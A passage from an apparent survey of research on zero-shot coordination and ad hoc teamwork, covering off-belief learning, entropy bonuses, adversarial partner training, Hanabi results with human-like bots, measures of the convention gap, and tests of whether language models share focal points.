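P(*h*) × P(*o*₁ | *h*) × … × P(*o*ₙ | *h*),

divided by the sum of the same product over all possible histories. The formula has no term for the partner's reasons. A hint that a card is green rules out every history in which it isn't, and does nothing else.

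An agent that does as well as possible with this belief, and expects its partner to do the same, has an optimal grounded policy. It can still give hints on purpose, because a partner who learns a card's colour will make good use of that fact, even without considering why it received the hint. Hu and colleagues prove that off-belief learning finds an optimal grounded policy from any π₀ that ignores private information.

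They also prove that each π₀ leads to only one π₁. The proof works backwards from the end of the game. At the last decision, the agent's belief depends only on π₀, which determines the value of every action. The values at the decision before it depend on that last choice, which is now known, and so on back to the first move. In self-play, the same reasoning is circular, because how Ben should read the light depends on when Ana turns it on, which depends on how he will read it.

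Ties between actions could still produce different policies, so the agent chooses each action with a probability proportional to exp(*Q*/*T*), where *Q* is the action's expected payoff and *T* is a small positive number. Actions with equal expected payoffs then get equal probabilities. This randomness lowers the expected payoff by at most *T*/*e* per move, where *e* is about 2.718.

The proof requires players to take turns. When they move at the same time, as in the dinner game, neither has a past action to interpret, and off-belief learning can settle on either restaurant, just as self-play can. Hu and colleagues suggest ordering the moves and hiding the first player's move until the second has chosen. With the ten levers, this only produces the equal-chances rule again, because the second player assumes that the first pulled a lever at random. Both players then avoid the odd lever and do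 far worse than two other-play agents. Off-belief learning is useful where actions can reveal facts, but here the second player learns nothing from the first player's pull before choosing.

### How far grounded play gets in Hanabi

Hanabi has far too many possible histories to list, and random players seldom reach the positions that good players do. Hu and colleagues therefore trained a second network to predict the agent's hidden cards as if all past play had been random. At each decision in a real game, the program draws a possible hand from this network, simulates the agent's action and the partner's reply with that hand, and trains the agent on the result.

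The grounded agents averaged 20.92 points with their own partners and 20.85 with agents from other runs. These scores are the best available estimate of what two players can achieve in Hanabi without any conventions. The agents knew both the colour and the number of more than 60 per cent of the cards they played. They knew only the number of another 28 per cent, and when the researchers examined those plays, they found that the card would have been safe in any colour.

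The grounded policy is level 1, and training again with it as π₀ produces level 2. A level-2 agent interprets past actions as the choices of a level-1 partner, who makes good moves and passes on useful facts. If that partner avoids a move that looks good, the agent infers that the partner can see something wrong with it. A level-3 agent assumes a level-2 partner, and so on.

| Training method | Score with its own partner | Score with agents from other runs |
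|---|---|---|
| Off-belief learning, level 1 | 20.92 | 20.85 |
| Off-belief learning, level 2 | 23.41 | 23.24 |
| Off-belief learning, level 3 | 23.93 | 23.68 |
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | 24.10 | 23.76 |
| Other-play and card prediction, same network | 24.14 | 21.77 |
| Level-k reasoning | 16.97 | 17.17 |

Most of the improvement comes at level 2, when the agent first draws conclusions from its partner's choices. From level 2 on, agents play fewer cards they know completely and more cards they have inferred to be playable.

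In the cat-and-dog game, the higher levels shouldn't change anything. A level-1 Ana almost never uses the light, and when she does, it is equally likely to be for either animal, so a level-2 Ben learns nothing from it. But Hu and colleagues' runs began to differ at the higher levels, because their agents saw the light so rarely that small training errors grew from one level to the next. The uniqueness theorem doesn't rule this out, since it describes an exact calculation that trained networks only approximate.

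Grounded play has another drawback in longer encounters. Hayler and colleagues point out that an agent which treats its partner's past actions as random ignores any convention the two have formed during the game. Suppose Ana and Ben play the cat-and-dog game ten times and see the animal after each round. If Ana pays to show it every time, they earn 70. She could instead turn on the light in the first round and let Ben decline, which earns them 1. Once they both see that the light went with a cat, they could keep using it to mean a cat and earn 10 in each of the other nine rounds, for a total of 91. Two people would probably do this, but two grounded agents would keep paying to show the animal in every round.

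### Making every run reach the same policy

Off-belief learning also takes a lot of computing time and needs a simulator that can replay the game from imagined positions. Forkel and colleagues needed more than 240 hours on one graphics processor to train six levels. They got slightly better results from ordinary self-play, which took more than 40 hours a run, by raising a setting that most researchers keep low.

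The setting, α, controls how much the training rewards randomness. An agent's entropy at a decision is −∑ π(*a*) log π(*a*), where π(*a*) is the probability of action *a*. It is zero if the agent always does the same thing and highest if all its actions are equally likely. Many training programs add a bonus of α times the entropy so that agents don't stop exploring too early. In earlier work on the cooking game Overcooked, α was at most 0.1 and sometimes only 0.005.

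The three-action game, where actions 1 and 2 can clash and action 3 is safe, shows why a larger bonus helps. In Forkel and colleagues' equations, training settles when each player chooses action *a* with probability proportional to exp(*Q*(*a*)/α). When α is small, training can settle with both players favouring action 1 or both favouring action 2. When α is above about 1.1, it can settle at only one point. At α = 1.2, each player chooses action 1 about 28 per cent of the time, action 2 about 28 per cent and action 3 about 44 per cent.

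Such random play earns only 0.69 on average. After training, however, the researchers make each agent always take its most probable action, so both players choose action 3 and get 1, whichever run they came from. In Forkel and colleagues' experiments with this game, agents from different runs stopped clashing somewhere between α = 1.0 and α = 1.2, which matches the calculation.

Their theorem extends this to every finite cooperative game of the kind they study. Each game has some threshold for α above which training has a single resting point and reaches it from any start. Entropy has only one peak, where all actions are equally likely, so a large enough entropy bonus eliminates the competing solutions. The policy at the resting point also treats equivalent options alike, because relabelling those options would produce a resting point too, and there is only one.

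Forkel and colleagues' theorem applies only to an agent that stores separate numbers for every situation it might face and follows the exact direction of improvement in infinitely small steps. It does not cover neural networks. The original version also guaranteed success for training in finite steps with noisy estimates, but they found a mistake in that part of the proof and withdrew the guarantee. They still believe it is true, but for finite steps they can prove only that if training above the threshold settles at all, it must settle on this policy.

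The kind of bonus also matters. Some programs also reward an agent for reaching situations where it can act randomly later. Forkel and colleagues add a second round to the three-action game, which players reach only if they have just earned 2, and which offers ten actions that give no reward. With this kind of bonus, agents benefit from reaching the second round because they can act randomly there, so raising α gives them more reason to settle on action 1 or action 2.

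### Strong entropy in Hanabi

Forkel and colleagues trained Hanabi agents with a low α of 0.01 and a higher one of 0.05, or 0.08 with five players.

| Players | Low α, own partners | Low α, other runs | Higher α, own partners | Higher α, other runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 24.51 | 15.45 | 24.48 | 24.45 |
| 3 | 24.76 | 3.57 | 24.48 | 24.28 |
| 4 | 24.59 | 0.31 | 24.34 | 24.10 |
| 5 | 24.09 | 0.32 | 23.32 | 21.27 |

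With two players, the larger bonus lowered agents' scores with their own partners by 0.03 points and raised their scores with strangers by 9. The previous record for play between separate runs was 24.30, set by a much more specialised method. In larger teams, private codes had severely hurt play with strangers, and the larger bonus removed nearly all of that damage. A different network raised the five-player score with strangers to 23.59.

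These results come from four or five runs per setting, and they also depend on a parameter other than α, which determines how far the program relies on its own estimate of future points instead of the points an agent later earned. When Forkel and colleagues lowered this parameter from 0.9 to 0.8 and kept α at 0.05, agents still scored 24.5 with their own partners, but their average with strangers fell from 24.5 to 16.2, with large differences between pairs. They suggest that errors in the estimate can favor one of several equivalent options and so break the symmetry. Networks that remember only their latest observation needed a much higher α than networks with a memory.

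A designer therefore can't simply copy the value 0.05. Instead, they can train several agents at each value of α, raising it until the agents do as well with each other as with the partners they trained with.

### Where strong entropy fails

Suppose the penalty for showing Ben the animal is 8 instead of 3. Showing it still earns 2, which is more than Ana gets by ending the game, so it remains the best choice for strangers. But according to the equation for the resting point, the private codes for the light disappear only when α reaches about 8, and entropy that strong makes Ben unreliable during training. At α = 8.3, he correctly names an animal he can plainly see only about 70 per cent of the time, and his move is worth only 6.6 on average.

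At a cost of 3, Ana expects 3.6 from showing him the animal, so she does it. At a cost of 8, she expects −1.4 and ends the game. She would show it at that cost only if α were below about 4, where the codes still appear. Forkel and colleagues found the same pattern in training. At a cost of 3, agents trained with α between 8.1 and 8.5 learned to show the animal, but at a cost of 8, no setting produced the best policy.

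In their one-round example, two players earn 3 if they match on either of two actions, 2 if they match on a third, and nothing otherwise. An agent trained with strong entropy faces a nearly random partner, so the actions worth 3 look better. It has no basis for choosing between them, so two such agents average 1.5, when they could have earned 2 by both taking the third action. This is a smaller version of the lever game, and strong entropy fails in it for the same reason the equal-chances rule does.

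The most serious failure is in Yokai, a cooperative game in which players secretly look at face-down cards and move them to group the colours. As α rose, the gap between performance with familiar and with unfamiliar partners closed only when the agents were too random to learn the game.

### No conventions, or the same ones?

Level-1 off-belief agents and Forkel and colleagues' agents both play about as well with strangers as with their own partners, but only the level-1 agents do so without conventions. The level-1 agents score about 21. Agents that score 24 or more read extra meaning into hints, which accounts for most of the difference in points. They succeed with agents from other runs because those agents have learned to read the same meaning.

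In Hanabi, an agent can work out part of what a hint implies from the rules and the goal. A hint conveys a fact and uses up a token, so a sensible partner will tend to give one about a card that matters soon. In the cat-and-dog game, the light conveys no fact and using it carries no penalty, so an agent can't connect it with a cat by reasoning about the game.

The rules of Hanabi don't determine every inference. Other-play agents usually hint a card's number to tell the partner to play it. Hu and colleagues rewarded colour hints early in training to produce agents that hint the colour instead. Their level-4 off-belief agents scored 21.78 with the colour-hinting agents but only 14.46 with the number-hinting ones. Another practice would have worked, so by Lewis's standard the off-belief agents still follow something like a convention. Separate runs converge on it because they share a training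 method, and an agent trained differently, or a person, may not follow it.

Grounded play doesn't protect an agent from this problem. Level-1 agents scored 13.21 with the colour-hinting agents and 10.83 with the number-hinting ones, and level-4 agents scored higher with both. A partner can take a grounded agent's hints at face value, but the grounded agent misses anything its partner means beyond the literal hint. Most good Hanabi players use hints to convey more than their literal meaning.

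### Results from 2026

*Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* tests whether pairing agents that differ only in their random seeds makes coordination look easier than it is. It started with 22 versions of other-play for Yokai, written for the study, which differed in network type and in many small details of the training program. It kept the 11 whose agents could score at least 5 with their own partners. Agents averaged 4.89 with partners from the same version and 4.85 with partners from other versions.

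That is encouraging for other-play, though one team produced all 22 versions from a single understanding of the method. Nobody has yet run this test on off-belief learning. Strong entropy may be more fragile, because the Hanabi scores changed so much with one other setting.

A newer approach does much better in Yokai. In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026) asked language models to write a policy as an ordinary computer program. Each model had two hours to write its program, test it against itself and revise it, and was told to make it work with independently written partners. The model had no access to other runs, and each run had a differently worded prompt. The table shows scores in the nine-card version of Yokai that Forkel and colleagues used.

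| Method | Score with its own partner | Score with partners from other runs |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 7.5 | 1.6 |
| Self-play with strong entropy | 7.5 | 4.1 |
| Other-play | 6.6 | 4.8 |
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | 4.5 | 2.8 |
| Programs by Claude Fable 5.1 | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| Programs by GPT-6 Astra | 7.5 | 7.3 |

Programs written by different models also worked well together, scoring higher than the best earlier result between runs of a single method. Some of the programs can handle the situation that grounded agents can't, because they signal which convention they will use, detect when the partner departs from it, and set up a new one. In one OvercookedV2 kitchen that requires this, other-play agents scored 175 with their own partners and −11 with strangers, while Claude Fable 5.1's programs scored 231 and 218, respectively.

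The language models may be drawing on shared ideas from their training text, which would give their programs common habits that agents trained from scratch lack. They may also have read about the games. Chirra and colleagues tested for this and found that GPT-6 Astra couldn't name any of the six OvercookedV2 kitchens, although its programs beat every earlier method in all of them. The programs also coordinated well in two new kitchens that the researchers designed. Memory of published solutions is therefore unlikely to explain the results, but Chirra and colleagues did not try to measure how much the models' general knowledge contributed.

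In two-player Hanabi, the trained agents still score much higher than the programs. Without any conventions in their instructions, the best programs averaged 19.5 with programs from other runs of the same model, while agents trained with strong entropy averaged 24.4. The programs also scored below the 20.85 that Hu and colleagues' grounded agents reached in 2021. Chirra and colleagues suspect that it is hard to write explicit rules for how a player's beliefs about its hidden cards should change over a long game.

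## How should an agent prepare for a partner that was built differently?

Agents trained with strong entropy average 24.4 in two-player Hanabi when paired with agents from other runs of the same method. They averaged only 11.6 when Chirra and colleagues paired them with two bots trained on records of human games. Ordinary self-play agents, which do much worse with each other, scored 13.6 with the same bots, so making the agents compatible with each other had not made them better partners for bots that learned from people.

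An agent can't expect a partner built differently to share the practices that runs of its own training method converge on, and a difference in a single setting can be enough to stop them from working well together. In *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient*, Lauffer, Shah and colleagues (2025) trained two groups of self-play agents that differed only in the size of their entropy bonus. The agents played in an Overcooked kitchen where one cook has to pass onions to the other. Agents within a group tended to play well together, but the two groups were completely incompatible.

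Researchers use the term ad hoc teamwork for the wider problem of making an agent that works well with teammates it has never met, whoever built them. *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes it from zero-shot coordination, where the partners come from the same training method. *A Minimax Approach to Ad Hoc Teamwork* (Villin, Kleine Buening and Dimitrakakis, 2025) lists three usual conditions: the players arrange nothing in advance, the agent can't control its teammates, and their goals at least partly overlap. Other-play requires the partner's designer to choose the same training rule. The agent's designer can't count on that here, and so has to guess what kinds of partner exist.

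### Training with many partners

The most common approach is to train a population of agents, usually by self-play, and then train one more agent to play well with all of them. If the population contains partners π₁ to π*ₙ*, and *J*(π, π*ⱼ*) is the score of policy π with partner π*ⱼ*, the new agent looks for the policy with the highest value of

(1/*n*) × the sum over *j* of *J*(π, π*ⱼ*).

When partners follow different codes, an agent can do well with all of them only by working out during the game which code its current partner follows. Population training can therefore teach an agent to adapt, but only to habits found in that population. *Symmetry-Breaking Augmentations for Ad Hoc Teamwork* (Hammond, Craggs and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an agent trained only with drivers who keep to one side of the road. It may fail with drivers who keep to the other side, even though their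 behavior is just a mirror image.

A version called fictitious co-play adds copies of each partner saved earlier in its training, so that the agent also meets less skilled players. Dizdarević and colleagues tried it in Hanabi with 144 partners, made up of four saved copies of each of 36 self-play agents. The resulting agent averaged 14.0 points with bots that imitate people, while an off-belief agent at level 4, trained with no population and no human data, averaged 21.0. The population result comes from a single training run, but it suggests that the conventions of 144 partners can still include very little that resembles human play.

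Hammond and colleagues get more variety from a small population of partners by relabelling the game. At the start of each training game, their program picks a random symmetry, such as a shuffle of Hanabi's five colours, and uses it to relabel everything the learning agent sees. It translates the agent's action back before carrying it out. To the agent, this looks the same as playing with a partner whose code has been relabelled. Five colours can be shuffled in 120 ways, so the agent can encounter up to 120 versions of a single partner's code.

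Other-play uses the same shuffling to keep codes from forming. In Hammond and colleagues' method, the partner already has a code, and the agent learns to recognise which version the partner is using. The method improved Hanabi scores with unfamiliar partners from the same population by up to 17 per cent, and it also helped with other-play agents, which were not in the training population.

Shuffling requires the designer to know the game's symmetries, and it helps only if the partners' codes depend on labels. Hammond and colleagues check for this dependence in advance by measuring how much a pair's score changes when they relabel one of its members. If the score barely changes, shuffling will add little. Shuffling also can't turn a partner that never uses the finesse into one that does.

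### When the worst partner is a saboteur

A designer could search for the partners an agent handles worst and train it with those, rather than rely on a population to cover every habit. This is maximin applied to training. One program, the adversary, learns to lower the agent's score while the agent learns to raise it. This works well in chess, where an opponent trying to win exposes real weaknesses, but in a cooperative game the adversary can lower the agent's score most easily by ruining the game for both players.

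Lauffer and colleagues illustrate this with a game like the dinner game, except that Ben has a third action that makes both players lose a point whatever Ana does.

| | Ben: Luigi's | Ben: Fabio's | Ben: spoil the evening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana: Luigi's | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Ana: Fabio's | 0 | 1 | −1 |

If an adversary takes Ben's place, Ana gets −1 whichever restaurant she chooses, so she has nothing to learn. An agent trained this way comes to expect no help from anyone.

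The same thing happens when researchers use adversarial training to produce a varied population. They reward agents for scoring well with their own partners and badly with each other, hoping to get different styles of play. In Overcooked's smallest standard kitchen, agents trained with two such methods scored at least 220 with their own partners and about 2 or less with the others. The scores were low because the agents recognised an unfamiliar partner and stood in front of the plate dispenser to stop the partner from serving food, although the results looked like great variety.

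### Adversaries that would suit someone

Lauffer and colleagues keep the adversary but allow it only policies that are a best response to some possible partner. Spoiling the evening is never a best response, so Ben can no longer do it. If Ana always goes to Luigi's, the worst Ben can do is go to Fabio's, which is allowed because it is the best response to an Ana who goes there. This gives Ana a reason to try Fabio's more often, and training settles when she chooses each restaurant half the time, which guarantees her an average payoff of 1/2.

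The restriction amounts to one round of the elimination that Lewis described, so it removes nothing in a pure matching game. With the ten levers, the agent would end up playing the maximin mixture and scoring about 0.1 on average. This kind of training is more useful in longer games, where an agent can see what its partner is doing and adjust.

Their algorithm, rational policy gradient, enforces the restriction with an extra agent called a manipulator:

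1. The adversary trains to score as highly as possible with the manipulator. It has no reason to learn sabotage, because that would lower its own score.
2. The manipulator works out how its own play will change what the adversary learns next. It then adjusts its play so that the adversary learns a policy that does badly with the agent under training.
3. The agent trains with the adversary and learns to cope with that policy.
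4. After training, the designer discards the manipulator.

The cat-and-dog game shows a loophole in the definition. An Ana who uses the light never shows Ben the animal, so a Ben who has trained only with her could name the wrong animal when he sees it and still be a best response to her. Lauffer and colleagues reduce this risk by including a small share of games between the adversary and the partners it will actually meet.

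In the small kitchen, agents trained to differ under this restriction scored 240 both with their own partners and with each other. The kitchen allowed hardly any real variety, and the earlier methods had produced only sabotage. The algorithm did find a real weakness in a self-play agent that scored 240 with its usual partner. The agent relied on both cooks circling the kitchen clockwise. When its partner went anticlockwise, which is also sensible, each waited for the other to move aside and the score fell to 4.6.

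Lauffer and colleagues also tested agents in a game where two players who can't see each other's position collect red or green coins and earn a reward for collecting the same colour. The table shows how agents scored with three kinds of adversary. The regret-seeking adversary looks for a partner that some other agent could do well with.

| How the agent was trained | Unrestricted adversary | Sensible adversary, lowest score | Sensible adversary, highest regret |
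|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 0 | 0.96 | 0.16 |
| With an unrestricted adversary | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| With a sensible adversary that lowers its score | 0 | 0.88 | 0.72 |
| With a sensible adversary that raises its regret | 0 | 0.85 | 0.84 |

No training helps an agent play with a partner that refuses to collect coins, and training with such a partner destroyed the agent's ability to play with anyone else. The self-play agent looked safe until the regret-seeking search found a partner that it failed to work with but should have been able to. These games are small, though, and the versions of Hanabi that Lauffer and colleagues used had only three or four colours.

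### Choosing the hardest mixture of known partners

Villin and colleagues avoid sabotage more simply, by fixing the population in advance and letting the adversary decide only how often the agent meets each partner. The agent then maximises its expected score under the least favourable mixture of partners. The minimax theorem guarantees that this contest has a solution when the population is finite. An agent that plays this solution can't average a lower score with any other mixture of the same partners.

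One hopeless partner could still spoil the training, since the adversary would choose it every time. Villin and colleagues suggest either leaving out partners with whom the agent's actions make no difference, or having the adversary maximise regret, which is zero with a partner nobody could help. Using regret takes more computing time, because the program must first estimate the best possible score with every partner.

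They tested both versions in two kitchens of a cooking game where each soup earns 20 points. They used ten partners for training and ten new ones for testing.

| Partners met in training | Training partners, average | Training partners, worst | New partners, average | New partners, worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture with the lowest score | 267 | 225 | 196 | 66 |
| Mixture with the highest regret | 232 | 144 | 172 | 65 |
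| Equal mixture | 210 | 97 | 151 | 34 |
| Copies of the agent only | 125 | 16 | 117 | 7 |

Concentrating on difficult partners improved the average as well as the worst case. The theory doesn't predict the better average. An agent that has fully learned to play with an equal mixture of partners should have the best average with that mixture, and it did in a small repeated game that Villin and colleagues could solve exactly. In the kitchens, the difficult partners seem to have made learning more effective.

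The lowest score fell from 225 to 66 with new partners. Villin and colleagues prove a limit on how much the score can drop when a new partner is similar to a familiar one, but that limit grows with the square of the game's length. Suppose a game lasts 100 steps, with rewards of up to 20 per step. If the new partner's action probabilities differ from the familiar partner's by a total of 0.01, the theorem allows a loss of up to 1,000 points, half the maximum score.

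Preparing for the worst partner can leave an agent unprepared for a good one. In one repeated prisoner's dilemma, where each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if neither betrays than if both do, the hardest partner always betrays. The agent trained on the hardest mixture of partners trained almost entirely with partners of this kind, so it never learned how to respond to one that cooperates.

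### Changing the kitchen instead of the partner

*Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* (Jha, Carvalho and colleagues, 2025) uses ordinary self-play with a single partner but changes the task in every game. It begins with a grid where two agents start on opposite sides and earn points by standing on different green squares. A self-play pair soon adopts a habit such as "red goes up, blue goes down", which fails with a partner from a pair that does the reverse. Agents trained by fictitious co-play can learn to take whichever square the partner leaves, but they fail when the squares move.

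When the squares and starting points change every time, a habit like "go up" doesn't help, so each agent has to respond to the positions of the squares and its partner. Agents trained this way scored 0.93 with unfamiliar partners on an arrangement they had never seen, where the best possible score was about 0.96.

Jha and colleagues then built a generator that can produce about 10¹⁷ solvable Overcooked kitchens. The generator left out the five standard kitchens, yet agents trained on the generated kitchens coordinated better with strangers in those five than agents that had trained there. Agents trained by fictitious co-play in a single kitchen scored zero in 100 other new kitchens.

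Eighty people also played with the agents in two of the standard kitchens. The cross-environment agents scored higher than agents trained by fictitious co-play but lower than those trained by E3T, which pairs an agent with a partly random partner and teaches it to predict that partner's moves. The E3T agents had the advantage of training in those kitchens. People still rated the cross-environment agents as better partners and collided with them less often. Jha and colleagues suggest that these agents had learned to get out of the way, which people like even when it lowers the score.

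This skill may not carry over to Hanabi. In the games Jha and colleagues used, both players see the whole board, so an agent can respond to what it sees its partner doing without interpreting a hint.

### Hanabi with people

In 2020, Hu and colleagues had 20 people play Hanabi with artificial partners. The players averaged 15.75 points with an other-play agent and 9.15 with a self-play agent. This was early evidence that removing arbitrary codes helps an agent cooperate with people, and not only with other programs.

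Two years later, *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (2022) compared two agents trained on human data with people who had each played Hanabi for more than 500 hours. The agents and the experts all played with strangers of mixed ability, under random usernames. Both agents scored higher than the experts overall. The experts clearly led only when they played with other experts, though each such comparison is based on few games. Playing with strangers is hard for people too. Many advanced players normally play with people they know so that they can discuss strategy between games.

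Trials with people are slow and difficult to repeat, so Dizdarević and colleagues built bots to stand in for human players. They first trained networks to predict the moves in 101,096 two-player games from hanab.live, a site where people play Hanabi online. These networks lost all their points in more than a tenth of games because they handled unfamiliar positions badly. Dizdarević and colleagues therefore trained them further by self-play, with a penalty for moving away from the human style. The finished bots average about 22.8 points when they play with each other. They predict a person's next move 63 per cent of the time, slightly less often than the networks trained only on human games.

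Researchers can test an agent in 1,000 games with these bots but can't train it with them. In the first results, the level-4 off-belief agent scored highest, with 21.0 points, compared with 13.9 for other-play and 10.2 for self-play. An agent trained to play with an imitator, using the 1,858 two-player games that the organisers released, scored 19.4. No method that used this small sample of human play produced a better partner than the off-belief agent, which was trained without any.

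The latest results are from Chirra and colleagues in November 2026. They also used a bot that players wrote to follow the H-group conventions, which the hanab.live community publishes and teaches. Their table can't be combined with the 2025 scores because the level-4 agent they tested averaged 19.7, compared with 21.0 in 2025.

| Agent | With bots trained on human games | With the convention bot |
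|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 13.6 | 4.0 |
| Self-play with strong entropy | 11.6 | 4.4 |
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | 19.7 | 5.2 |
| Off-belief learning, level 6, another training program | 14.9 | 5.6 |
| Program by Claude Fable 5.1 | 19.3 | 14.9 |
| The same, given the conventions in writing | 18.2 | 20.3 |
| Self-play guided by a GPT-6 Astra program, given the conventions | 21.8 | 22.0 |

The two off-belief agents differ by almost five points with the same human-like bots, so a method's name is a weak guide to how well an agent will score. The highest scores came from a combination of methods. A language model turned the written conventions into a program, and a neural network then trained by self-play with an extra reward for choosing the same moves as that program. Paired with the convention bot, the network scored more than the 21.1 that the bot scores with a copy of itself.

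Reading the conventions helped Claude Fable 5.1's program play with the bot that follows them strictly, but not with the bots trained on human games. According to Dizdarević and colleagues, people on the site mix and adapt the conventions, so the official version may only partly predict how they play. Neither study tested its agents with people.

### How much do people read into a hint?

Scores show that partners misunderstand each other, but not what they misunderstand. Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari (2026) measure this more directly in *The Convention Gap*. Each time a player plays a card in Hanabi, they calculate the chance that it will fail, using only the literal content of the hints and the cards the player can see. The convention gap is the average of these predicted failure rates minus the actual failure rate.

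Suppose hints have shown that a card is red or blue and not a 1. The red stack has reached 1 and the blue stack 3, so only the red 2 and the blue 4 are playable. Eight unseen cards still fit the hints: two blue 4s, one red 2 and five unplayable cards. The predicted failure rate is therefore 5/8, or 62.5 per cent. If players played such cards and failed only 5 per cent of the time, the gap would be 57.5 percentage points.

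Fukushima and colleagues prove that the gap is zero over many games if the shuffle is fair, the player uses only the record of the game, and the partner's choices convey nothing beyond their literal content. But a positive gap doesn't prove that the players share a convention, because a partner who tends to hint playable cards also produces one.

*What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions* (Fukushima and Puphal, 2026) compared people with off-belief agents on this scale. The human data cover 9,017 plays by 155 people on hanab.live.

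| Player | Predicted failures | Actual failures | Convention gap, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off-belief level 1 (grounded) | 7.8% | 6.3% | 1.6 |
| Level 2 | 15.4% | 3.0% | 12.4 |
| Level 3 | 19.1% | 2.2% | 16.9 |
| Level 4 | 22.3% | 2.5% | 19.9 |
| Level 5 | 24.1% | 2.4% | 21.7 |
| People | 31.4% | 5.3% | 26.2 |

People played cards that looked much riskier than the grounded agents' cards, yet failed slightly less often. They would have failed more often, 15.6 per cent of the time, if they had always played the card with the lowest predicted risk. But a larger gap between predicted risk and actual failure rate doesn't mean better play, since level-5 agents average 24.2 points and these people averaged 18.5.

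About three quarters of the level-5 gap comes from playing a card as soon as the partner hints its colour. If the hint meant only what it literally says, these plays should fail 41 per cent of the time, but less than 1 per cent do. People have almost the same gap in this situation. Across the conventions that both groups use, people are not significantly closer to level 5 than to level 2.

The human surplus is concentrated in hints about one card that are meant to make the partner play another, as in the finesse. When people played a card just after a colour hint about a different card, the gap was 61 points, compared with 14 for level-5 agents, which rarely made such plays. In the clearest cases, where no hint had ever pointed to the card people played, the predicted failure rate was 70 per cent and the actual rate was 6 per cent. Fukushima and Puphal suggest that off-belief learning may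 be unable to produce such hints, because each level starts from how the level below would have acted.

These people learned the finesse from the conventions their community teaches, rather than working it out with a stranger during the game, so the figure of 26.2 describes trained players and not people in general. Agents can learn it from the same source. Chirra and colleagues' programs also used the finesse once the language models had read the conventions.

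People also look for meaning in the hints of artificial partners. Fukushima and colleagues examined 2,040 games in which 228 people played with one of three rule-based agents. Full and Intentional choose hints to prompt a particular action from the person, while Outer gives informative hints without this aim. People took similar risks with all three, playing cards with a predicted failure rate of about 40 per cent, but they failed 14 per cent of the time with Full, 18 per cent with Intentional and 34 per cent with Outer. Outer's hints ruled out more possibilities across the whole hand, but the cards they pointed to were less often playable. When people played a card straight after a hint, they failed 31 per cent of the time with Outer and about 8 per cent with each of the others.

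## Do language models share focal points with each other and with people?

Language models learn from text that people wrote, so the options that stand out to people may also stand out to the models. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* tests this with the 28 questions that Bardsley and colleagues put to people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. The main comparison covers seven models: three versions of Meta's Llama, two of Alibaba's Qwen and two sizes of OpenAI's GPT-oss. The paper tests more than 20 models in all, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Pro. Each model answered each question 90 times, 30 for each of three random orderings of the options.

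The models did the same pick, guess and coordinate tasks as the people, but were told that any partner was another language model. A group's score is its coordination index multiplied by the number of options, so random choice scores 1 and perfect agreement with five options to choose from scores 5.

| | Pick | Guess | Coordinate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam: people | 1.12 | 1.27 | 1.85 |
| Amsterdam: Llama models | 2.02 | 1.79 | 2.24 |
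| Amsterdam: Qwen models | 1.77 | 1.82 | 1.92 |
| Nottingham: people | 1.20 | 1.98 | 2.18 |
| Nottingham: Llama models | 2.21 | 2.01 | 2.50 |
| Nottingham: Qwen models | 1.99 | 2.11 | 2.14 |

Models from one family matched each other about as well as people did, or better. But when people tried to match, their scores rose by 65 per cent in Amsterdam and 82 per cent in Nottingham, while the models' scores rose by only 8 to 13 per cent. Most of the models' agreement was therefore present even when they weren't trying to match. A mixed group of all seven models still matched about as well as people in Amsterdam, but clearly worse than people in Nottingham.

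### Where models miss what people choose

Three of the Nottingham questions produced the largest gaps.

| Options | People trying to match | Models trying to match |
|---|---|---|
| Friday lunchtime, Monday morning, Saturday night, Sunday night, Wednesday evening | Saturday night | Split between two answers |
| Colorado, Florida, Louisiana, Nevada, Ontario | Florida | Usually the first option listed |
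| Win champagne, chocolate, money, nothing or a trophy | Money | Most often chocolate |

On the prize question, people scored 4.33. The models scored 2.71 when they tried to match and 2.80 when they simply picked, so trying did not help them. On another question, many models chose 1979 from a list of five years because it was the only prime number, while people guessing a partner's choice mostly chose 2000.

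The researchers used GPT-5.2 to sort the answers by the features that make an option stand out, such as being unique, central or extreme. In Nottingham, people drew on most of these features, while GPT-oss-120B, the larger GPT-oss model, mostly chose central options.

Models also relied on the order of the list. They often explained that they had taken the first option because another model would probably do the same. This does no better than chance unless both see the list in the same order. The experiment may overstate how well this works, because each question had only three orderings. Two runs therefore shared an ordering about a third of the time, and a model that always took the first of five options would have scored at least 1.6.

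In tests at low, medium and high reasoning effort, GPT-oss did not clearly improve with more reasoning, and it sometimes did worse. GPT-oss-120B often wrote a more elaborate argument and then fell back on an arbitrary rule, such as taking the first option.

### Telling a model where its partner is from

The researchers tried adding three kinds of instruction. The first recommended the option most different from the others. The second listed four features that make an option stand out and told the model to look for them. The third told the model that it came from Amsterdam or Nottingham and that its partner was a person from the same city. The table gives the scores for the coordinate task.

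| Added instruction | Amsterdam: Llama | Amsterdam: Qwen | Nottingham: Llama | Nottingham: Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.24 | 1.92 | 2.50 | 2.14 |
| Most different option | 2.39 | 2.17 | 2.29 | 1.69 |
| Four features | 2.17 | 2.08 | 2.05 | 1.77 |
| Shared city | 2.59 | 2.80 | 2.66 | 2.31 |

Only the shared-city instruction markedly improved the mixed group of models, which then matched or beat people in both cities. Models from different companies have different tendencies, and this instruction gives them the same outside reference point. With it, nearly all of them chose Saturday night on the question about days and times. But every model has to receive the instruction, so their designers need a small agreement in advance.

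Members of a group can score highly by matching each other, even if they rarely match members of another group. When told to look for the most different option, models almost always chose Ontario, the only place on the list outside the United States. Their score rose to 2.86, almost level with people's 2.88, but people had mostly chosen Florida, so a model paired with a person would usually have failed to coordinate.

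The researchers also mixed people's answers with GPT-oss-120B's. In the coordinate task, the mixed pool scored lower than people alone, by 0.54 in Amsterdam and 0.87 in Nottingham. The shared-city instruction reduced these gaps to 0.09 and 0.49.

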